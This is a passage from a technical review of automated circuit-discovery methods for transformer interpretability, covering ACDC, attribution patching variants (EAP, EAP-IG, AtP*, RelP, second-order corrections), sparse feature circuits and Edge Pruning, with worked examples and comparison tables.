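Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For ACDC on IOI, pairs of 100-edge circuits found by noising disagreed on an average of 3.4 more edges than pairs found by the combined search. With 5,000 edges, the gap was 127. They attribute ACDC's randomness to the search order.

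The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues conceded that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, but adding a second OR branch should not improve faithfulness. When they removed each circuit and ran the rest of the model, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising one, which suggests that fewer working alternatives remained.

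### Two rival methods and a way to compare them

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods from earlier work on pruning and probing, which they adapted to use corrupted activations.

Head importance scoring, which Michel, Levy and Neubig introduced in 2019, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component. For a component C and a metric F, the score is

importance of C = average of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |,

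where C(x) and C(x′) are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient gives the rate at which F changes as C's output changes, and the formula multiplies this rate by the size of the change. The method ranks all components and keeps the top k. In the OR network, a small change in a or b leaves m at 1, so both gradients are zero. On Conmy and colleagues' own OR gate, the method accordingly missed both inputs.

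Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, is a mask-learning method. It gives each component a weight between 0 (fully corrupted) and 1 (fully clean), then adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent. The objective rewards matching the full model's output and penalises keeping many components, with a coefficient λ setting the penalty's strength. At the end, it rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

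Both rivals select nodes, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit. They then scored all three methods against reference circuits from earlier manual studies, using two rates:

- The true-positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method found.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that the method wrongly included.

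Changing τ, λ or k gives circuits of different sizes, and each circuit is a point on a graph of the two rates. The points form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 for a method that separates the two groups of edges perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing.

This area can be high even when much of a circuit is wrong. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 of the 32,923 edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph. Suppose a method returns 2,000 edges, and 1,000 of them are in the reference circuit. Half of its edges are wrong, yet its true-positive rate is 96% and its false-positive rate is only 3%, because so many edges are outside the reference circuit. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), ACDC, two gradient-based methods and a graph-learning method had similar areas, but the graph-learning method recovered fewer correct edges when circuits were capped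 at the reference circuit's size.

The reference circuits are also unreliable as ground truth. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to reconstruct the edges. They connected every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, and connected all the MLP layers. The resulting circuit has a logit difference of 3.24 on their prompts, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

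The Docstring reference circuit is worse. It has 37 edges and a logit difference of −1.6, so it ranks a wrong argument name above the correct one, whereas the full model's logit difference is 0.48. With τ = 0.095, ACDC found a very similar circuit with 34 edges and a logit difference of −1.7. A method can therefore closely match a reference circuit and still return a circuit that fails the task. A flaw in the reference circuit can also cause a disagreement. ACDC included head 1.0, which was not in the original manual circuit, and the researchers who found that circuit later added the head to improve its performance.

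### How the methods scored

The table gives the areas under the ROC curves with resample ablation. The last two rows are for toy models compiled with tracr, a tool that converts a program into the weights of a transformer. One model calculates the proportion of x's so far in a list, and the other reverses a list. The circuit is built into these models, so the answer key does not depend on human judgement.

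| Task | Metric | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| IOI | logit difference | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
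| Compiled, proportion | squared distance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Compiled, reversal | squared distance | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

With KL divergence, ACDC came first on all three language tasks. With the task's own metric, it fell to last place on IOI and Greater-Than. (A figure below 0.5 need not mean that a method did worse than guessing. Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the circuits they had, which lowers the area wherever there are gaps.)

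The best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The metric is the total probability of the numbers above 17 minus that of the others. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. On average, 68 edges picked at random would include fewer than one from that circuit.

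But the reference circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only 26% of them. The run also used probability difference with τ = 0.01585, and over the full range of thresholds this metric gave an area of just 0.46. The result shows that ACDC can pick out a correct outline of a known circuit at a well-chosen threshold, but a researcher studying a new behaviour has no reference circuit to help choose that threshold.

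On IOI, a run with KL divergence and τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed the negative name movers. KL divergence can detect these heads because it increases whenever the output departs from the full model's, but they appeared only at much lower thresholds. A run with τ = 0.00398 returned them in a circuit of 443 edges, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. When the metric is logit difference, no threshold recovers the negative name movers. With that metric, ACDC deletes an edge if the logit difference falls by less than τ. Deleting an edge from a negative name mover makes the logit difference rise, so ACDC always removes these edges.

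Conmy and colleagues tried having the search match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but found this unstable. When H has a higher logit difference than the full model, deleting a helpful edge brings the two closer together, so the search deletes it, though it would keep the same edge if H's logit difference were lower than the model's. Whether an edge stays therefore depends on which edges the search deleted before it. In an early version of ACDC, the logit difference of H ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run.

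Changing the ablation had equally large effects. On both compiled models, ACDC did poorly when ablated activations were replaced with corrupted ones, but with zero ablation it recovered the circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. Later work showed that the original failure was partly an artefact of the setup. On IOI, zero ablation instead lowered ACDC's area from 0.87 to 0.54. Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC is not robust and that their results do not support a general ranking of the methods.

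### Searching a network that lacks the behaviour

Conmy and colleagues also ran two tests that need no reference circuit. Both used induction, which means continuing a sequence from earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, the model should predict "ley". The model was a two-layer, attention-only transformer whose graph had 305 edges.

The simpler test compared the KL divergence of circuits with similar numbers of edges. Among circuits with more than 20 edges, the best all came from ACDC, although its lead was slight.

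The other test checked whether the methods would find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues made a reset network by shuffling the weights that compute each layer's queries, keys and values, along with the biases of any MLP layers. This destroys the behaviour but leaves properties such as the average size of the activations largely unchanged. Each method then searched the reset network for a subgraph whose output matched that of the original network. Since the reset network has no induction mechanism, a method that succeeded would have assembled the right output from unrelated parts.

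All the methods matched the trained model's output much more closely when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one, so they do respond to a real mechanism. But with zero ablation, head importance scoring and subnetwork probing could also improve the match in the reset network. Subnetwork probing could do so to some extent with corrupted activations too. Conmy and colleagues took this as evidence that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. It also means that a search that tries enough subgraphs can improve its faithfulness score without finding a mechanism.

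### What a search costs

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge for each prompt. A graph with n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A model with ten times as many nodes needs about a hundred times as many passes, and each pass through the larger model also takes longer.

This cost is linear in the number of edges, though some later descriptions wrongly call it exponential. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that ACDC avoids searching through all the possible subgraphs, whose number is exponential, and *SafeSeek* (2026) also describes the cost as linear.

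The search is slow. The nine-head IOI run took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, with 50 prompts and a graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Larger runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Splitting the nodes by token position makes the graph much bigger, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) says ACDC would then take an impractical amount of time. The tests are also hard to run in parallel because each one depends on which edges the search has already deleted.

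*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each test by keeping full numerical precision only for the attention head under test and using lower precision elsewhere. This cuts ACDC's running time by up to 80%, but the search still has to test the edges one by one.

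## 2023–2026: estimating every connection's effect from gradients

Testing edges one at a time, as ACDC does, becomes impractical in large models and detailed graphs. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion nodes if each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt counts as one (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster substitute for activation patching, estimates the effects of all nodes or edges at once from one gradient computation. These estimates can be badly wrong, and most later methods try to correct them.

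### One backward pass for all the edges

Let e be the value that an edge carries on the clean prompt and e′ its value on the corrupted prompt. Write L(e) for the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of that one value. Activation patching measures L(e′) − L(e) by running the model again with e′ in place. Attribution patching instead uses a first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value:

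L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

The result is the edge's attribution score. The calculation treats the gradient ∂L/∂e as constant from e to e′.

Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −3). The score is (−2)(0.5) + (0)(−3) = −1, so corrupting the edge should lower the metric by about 1. The metric is more sensitive to the second coordinate, but that coordinate adds nothing to the score because it is the same on both prompts.

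One backward pass is enough for every edge because a node's input is a plain sum. Adding a small amount to one term has the same effect as adding it to any other, so all the edges that enter a node share one gradient. The score of the edge from u to v is therefore

score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂L/∂v,

where z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The computation has four steps:

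1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Work backwards from the metric through the clean run to get the gradient at the input of every node.
4. For each edge, multiply the difference from steps 1 and 2 by the gradient from step 3.

Scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, instead of one forward pass per edge. Conmy and colleagues had already ranked whole components with nearly the same formula, under the name head importance scoring, and the new step was to apply it to edges.

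### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned these scores into a discovery method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP averages each edge's absolute score over a set of prompt pairs, sorts the edges, and keeps the top k. Unlike ACDC, it does not remeasure effects after removing an edge, so every score is computed on the intact model.

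Absolute values keep an edge's effects from cancelling out when it raises the metric on half of the prompts and lowers it on the other half. They also keep edges that work against the right answer, which ACDC always deletes when its metric is the logit difference. On IOI, edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the negative name movers had mostly positive scores. Edges from heads earlier in the circuit, including the S-inhibition heads, had scores centred on zero. Only six edges outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

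EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues preferred. The gradient of KL(P‖Q) with respect to the logit of a token x is

Q(x) − P(x),

where P is the full model's distribution and Q the altered model's. EAP computes its gradient on the unaltered clean run, where Q and P are the same, so the gradient is zero for every token and every edge gets a score of zero. The divergence is at its minimum there, and a first-order estimate registers only slope. Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric.

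EAP and ACDC were compared on IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than by how well they recovered the reference circuits. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. EAP also had the largest average area and used a small fraction of the compute ACDC needed.

### Poor estimates, good circuits

EAP succeeds even though its estimates are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues patched every edge of the small Docstring model and compared the true effects with the attribution scores. The scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. The weak correlation alone explains this low slope, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. A fitted slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the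 two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the true effects and the scores vary by about the same amount.

However, some of the outliers were clear overestimates. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the values of some of these edges from clean to corrupted. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. All the edges they examined came from the model's embeddings. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

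EAP can find a good circuit from inaccurate estimates because it uses them only to choose which edges to keep. Suppose six edges have true effects of 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and EAP estimates them as 1, 1, 4, 0, 0 and 0. R² is only 0.09, but the three highest-scoring edges are still the three with nonzero effects. Most edges in a real network have almost no effect, so a method can do well by separating them from the rest, even if it misjudges the sizes of the large effects.

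A method could estimate every edge's individual effect perfectly and still disagree with a reference circuit, because human researchers assembled the reference circuits from many kinds of evidence, not just by picking the edges with the largest individual effects. For example, the two could disagree about the earlier heads in the IOI circuit, whose edges tend to score near zero.

Since EAP is fast and ACDC measures real effects, Syed and colleagues also combined them on Docstring, using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest. The combination matched the reference circuit better than EAP alone. They recommend this order for future work, though ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP has discarded.

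### When the gradient is zero

Overestimates waste effort, but a later patching experiment can expose them. An important edge with a score near zero is more likely to go unnoticed. Such a score occurs when a component is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input no longer affect its output.

Suppose a network outputs min(z, 1), with z = 3 on the clean prompt and z = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching z changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The function is flat at z = 3, so its gradient there is 0 and EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

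Integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a model, averages the gradient along the whole path between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 while z is below 1 and 0 above it. Since z is below 1 for a third of the path from 0 to 3, the average gradient is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exact. In practice, one samples the gradient at a few points:

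| Method | Values of z where it takes the gradient | Average gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps | 1.5, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Five steps | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Ten steps | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, … 3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Exact integral | the whole path | 0.333 | −1 |

Five steps recover only 60% of the effect, but that is enough to keep the edge from dropping to the bottom of the ranking.

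Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, doesn't move each edge's value separately, which would require different runs for different edges. Instead, it blends the two prompts at the input. If x is the list of token embeddings for the clean prompt and x′ the list for the corrupted one, the score is

score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂v,

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, …, m. With m = 5, the first run uses an input that is 20% clean and 80% corrupted, the second 40% clean, and so on up to the clean prompt itself. These blends do not correspond to any text, but the model can process them as vectors. With m = 1, the formula is ordinary EAP.

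EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the blended inputs give a different output from the clean prompt, so only the last of the five gradients is zero.

Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps to compute the integral accurately. Hanna and colleagues found that faithfulness hardly changed once they used at least three, and chose five to be safe. They suggest that this is because the two prompts are close together, or because finding circuits doesn't require an accurate integral. Averaging the gradients on just the clean and corrupted prompts is simpler and did about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. In the saturation example, it would estimate the effect as −1.5, which is too large but has the right sign.

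### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and actual activation patching of each edge, judging them by faithfulness rather than by resemblance to a reference circuit. They also replaced the top-k rule, which often selects edges that have no path to the output within the circuit. Their replacement starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.

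Their aim of 85% faithfulness from 1–2% of the edges allows a circuit about 325 to 650 edges.

| Task | Prompt and answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John… John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | With logit difference, EAP and EAP-IG level off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG are behind patching up to 500 edges, but both pass 0.8 |
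| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → above 41 | EAP-IG is about 0.1 ahead of EAP in small circuits |
| Capital–Country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 ahead of EAP at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits are completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges, and the other methods avoid this failure |
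| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP is about halfway there |

EAP-IG with the task's own metric did at least as well as EAP on all six tasks, but it did not always meet the aim. It stayed well short of 85% on IOI, and its fully faithful Hypernymy circuit has about 6% of the model's edges. Hanna and colleagues are wary of the Hypernymy circuit because it is more faithful than those based on real patching. The circuit may leave out heads that work against the right answer, which would improve its performance for the wrong reason.

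EAP fails on subject–verb agreement because it scored a single edge too low, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the other methods ranked highly. EAP also chose many heads with no incoming edges. These heads receive only corrupted input and cannot pass on the clean signal, so Hanna and colleagues prune them. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning removed the entire EAP circuit.

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG does better because it estimates patching effects more accurately. Its scores correlate with the true effects at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its average error is hardly smaller, and it ranks the full set of edges less accurately than EAP does. Its top 50 or so edges, however, agree better than EAP's with the top edges from activation patching.

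The OR gate from the ACDC example suggests another reason. With m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), activation patching and EAP both give each edge a score of 0. EAP-IG changes the whole input, so a and b rise together from 0 to 1, assuming both respond linearly to the blend. The gradient is 1 until they reach one half and 0 afterwards, which gives each edge a score of −0.5, or −0.4 with five steps. These scores are wrong as estimates of the effect of patching either edge alone, but they identify both branches of the gate.

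### Matching a known circuit is not enough

A method can find nearly all the parts of a known circuit without finding the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues tested this by taking the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

Overlap counts every part equally, but a circuit can fail because of one missing part. On subject–verb agreement, at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. But EAP's circuit was much less faithful than EAP-IG's, probably because it lacked the edge into the first MLP layer.

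The overlap between two tasks' circuits does not reliably predict how faithful each circuit is on the other task. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of nodes the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits for Hypernymy and Capital–Country had an overlap of 0.58. When run on the other task, the Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 and the Capital–Country circuit only 0.2. No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both figures. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, but mainly because of pairs where both were very low or both were very high. Moderate overlap was a poor predictor of faithfulness.

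This weakens the original case for EAP, which relied on agreement with reference circuits. It also affects ACDC's results, since Conmy and colleagues scored methods the same way. Overlap with a reference circuit may still help judge completeness when that circuit is reliable.

### EAP-IG in larger models

Hanna and colleagues repeated their comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which have 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. Whenever the two methods clearly differed, EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits. Finding the circuits now took less time than measuring their faithfulness.

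*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used EAP-IG on newer open models to study whether they expect a noun for something living or non-living. After "The victim was examined by the", a person is likely, whereas after "The victim was blinded by the", an object or event is more plausible. The metric was the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

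| Model | Share of edges needed for 85% faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.74% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small | 7–13% |

Only Qwen's circuit is as small as those Hanna and colleagues aimed for. In all four models, most of the important components were MLP layers. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring edges brought faithfulness below 0.1, so a small part of each circuit is essential even when the circuit is large.

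These results apply only to prompts on which the models showed the expected preference, which were fewer than half of the pairs in each case. Punzo and colleagues also measured faithfulness by denoising the circuit, a weaker check than noising the complement.

### AtP*: saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues used attribution patching to choose which experiments to run. They ranked the nodes by score, then patched the highest-ranked ones to check them. This removes false positives, so they concentrated on important nodes that the ranking misses. They found two common causes of these misses and proposed a fix for each, calling the improved method AtP*.

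One cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the first position's attention score minus the second's. Suppose also that s is 8 on the clean prompt, a patched query reduces it to 0, and the metric is twice the weight. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, so the true effect is about −1. But attribution patching estimates it as −0.005, because it uses the slope at s = 8, where the curve is almost flat.

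AtP* recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient. This gives the right answer in this example because the metric depends linearly on the weight. Recalculating the weights for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, sometimes in opposite directions. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99 and reduces the estimated total to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

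To prevent this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. If blocking a layer removes the indirect effect, the estimate from that pass shows the direct effect. AtP* then averages the absolute values of the estimates.

On one prompt pair in Pythia-12B, the repair for queries and keys accounted for most of the improvement. Kramár and colleagues also examined three MLP neurons that the second repair had recovered. In two, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, as expected if large effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so this explanation does not apply to it. They also propose patching random groups of the nodes that still have low scores and using the results to set a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

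### RelP: replacing the gradient

AtP* corrects the calculation at particular points, whereas relevance patching replaces the gradient throughout the network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among the components that produced it. The score has the same form as before,

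(z′ − z) · ρ,

but ρ comes from a backward pass with modified rules. These rules treat certain quantities as constants, among them the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation layer.

The rule for GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2's MLP layers, shows how this can help. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −0.75, the output is −0.17 and the slope is almost exactly 0. If patching moves x to 0, the output rises to 0, a change of 0.17. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of about 0. The rule holds the factor fixed at Φ(−0.75) = 0.227, which gives an estimate of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. This matches the true change exactly only because the patched input is 0, but the rule avoids treating an active neuron as irrelevant just because its slope is near 0.

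Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. RelP was consistently closer to activation patching, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the most extreme case, the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.006 to 0.956. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

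Its attention rule treats the attention weights as constants, so the score omits any effect that works by changing where a head attends. AtP* was designed to recover such effects, and the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way.

RelP and EAP-IG can also produce very different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran both on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, by the same measure as above, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani built the circuits from whole heads and MLP layers, and EAP-IG's circuits in the Gemma models were almost entirely MLP layers, which helps explain why its circuits for different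 tasks overlap so much.

### A second-order correction

Another option is to keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect of changing an activation by δ as

effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching uses only the first term. Suppose the metric is a², with a = 3 on the clean prompt and a = 1 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient is 6 and δ is −2, so the first term is −12. The second is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, which brings the estimate to −8.

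The Hessian of a real network is too large to store, but an extra backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score, here 4/12 = 0.33. A score near 1 is a warning that the correction could change the estimate completely.

They argue that repairs to individual nonlinearities, such as AtP*'s recalculation of attention, leave most of the error uncorrected. In three model families, the curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the metric, which depends on the whole network downstream. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates made them much worse.

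A single correction can fail when δ is large. In the earlier example with min(z, 1), the second derivative at z = 3 is also zero, so the correction is zero. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into equal parts and recalculates both terms at the start of each part. With five steps, it estimates the effect as −0.6, the same as five-step integrated gradients.

Each figure in the table is the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

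| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

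On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Using five steps fixed this, but every method Zhang and Wang used still made large errors on factual recall. The correction clearly beat integrated gradients on some tasks but tied with it on most.

Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. That figure is for a version that follows a separate path for each head. EAP-IG scores all the edges together and takes far less compute, so the 25 GPU-day figure does not show that EAP-IG is impractical on a model of Llama's size.

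The correction must also treat each head separately, so attribution patching loses some of its speed. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest correcting only the heads with a high reliability score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

More accurate scores modestly changed which heads were selected. On IOI, attribution patching identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the correction identified all 20. The correction helped most with head 4.11, one of Wang and colleagues' previous token heads, which ranks 7th by true effect. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

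### Scoring learned features

All these methods can score units other than heads and MLP layers, which often carry several unrelated pieces of information at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active on any given input:

z = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε.

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a plural noun.

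Marks, Rager and colleagues used these features as the nodes of a graph in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Substituting the sum into the formula for attribution patching splits a component's score into parts:

(z′ − z) · g = Σ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(vᵢ · g) + (ε′ − ε) · g,

where g is the gradient at z. If an MLP layer has a score of −1.2, for instance, two features might account for −0.7 and −0.2 and the error for −0.3. A quarter of the layer's estimated effect would then have no interpretation.

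Marks and colleagues keep the reconstruction error as a separate node and score it like a feature. Without it, the graph would describe a slightly different network from the one under study. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs reduced it less. A feature circuit may therefore be faithful partly because of error nodes that nobody can interpret.

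Marks and colleagues also use integrated gradients to deal with saturation, but they blend the activations at each stage of the network instead of the inputs, which requires separate runs for every stage. Hanna and colleagues applied the same approach to heads and MLP layers and found it slower than EAP-IG and about equally faithful. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and found that it was about as faithful as integrated gradients and didn't need the extra runs.

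Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), avoid the approximation by changing the model. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that use sparse features to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. For a single prompt, it then fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. This makes each feature's input a linear function of the earlier features' activity, so activity times gradient gives the exact contribution of one feature to another within the replacement model. The method measures each contribution against a baseline where the source feature is zero, so it needs no corrupted prompt.

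The transcoders also leave an error, which the graph adds back as error nodes at every layer so that the replacement model's output on that prompt matches the original's. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see how much they influence the answer but cannot trace that influence further back.

Fixing the attention weights has a drawback similar to that of RelP's attention rule. On the IOI prompt, a graph built this way could show "Mary" reaching the output, but it would not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Most of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found serves to determine where the name movers attend.

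## 2024–2026: learning which connections to keep

Attribution methods score each edge on its own and keep the highest-scoring ones, which assumes that an edge matters as much in a small circuit as in the intact model. In the ACDC example, the edges from heads A and B into the OR gate both score zero, yet dropping both lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5. ACDC avoids this mistake because it measures again after each deletion, but it never goes back to an edge it has already kept or deleted.

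A learned mask gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to switch off as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. If the numbers for A and B both fall too far, the output gets worse and gradient descent raises at least one of them again.

### The objective

The best-known method of this kind is Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. It runs circuits in the same way as Hanna and colleagues, but lets the switch i(u,v) on the edge from u to v take any value from 0 to 1. At 0.7, for example, node v receives 70% of the clean signal and 30% of the corrupted one. The model's own weights never change. The search looks for the circuit C that solves

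minimise the average of KL(full model ‖ C), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c,

where |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the whole graph, and c is the required sparsity, the share of edges removed.

Gradient descent can't apply a hard limit directly, so Bhaskar and colleagues add a penalty to the KL divergence:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the current sparsity and t is a target that rises steadily from 0 during training. The procedure also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the penalty, so that the sparsity keeps up with the target.

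### Making a yes-or-no choice trainable

A circuit must either include or exclude each edge, but rounding fractional switch values at the end can ruin the result. In the OR network, setting the switches for A and B to 0.5 each gives m = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, the same as keeping one edge in full. If the penalty is the sum of the switches, it is also the same for both solutions. Rounding the halves will then either keep both edges or delete both, and deleting both breaks the gate.

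Edge Pruning deals with this by making the switches random. It uses the hard concrete distribution from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (2017). Each edge has one adjustable parameter θ, which can be any real number. At every training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ( θ + ⅔ · ln(u/(1 − u)) ),
i = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)),

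where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any real number into one between 0 and 1 (and s is now a number for one edge, not the sparsity). The second line stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it. Anything below 0 becomes exactly 0, and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

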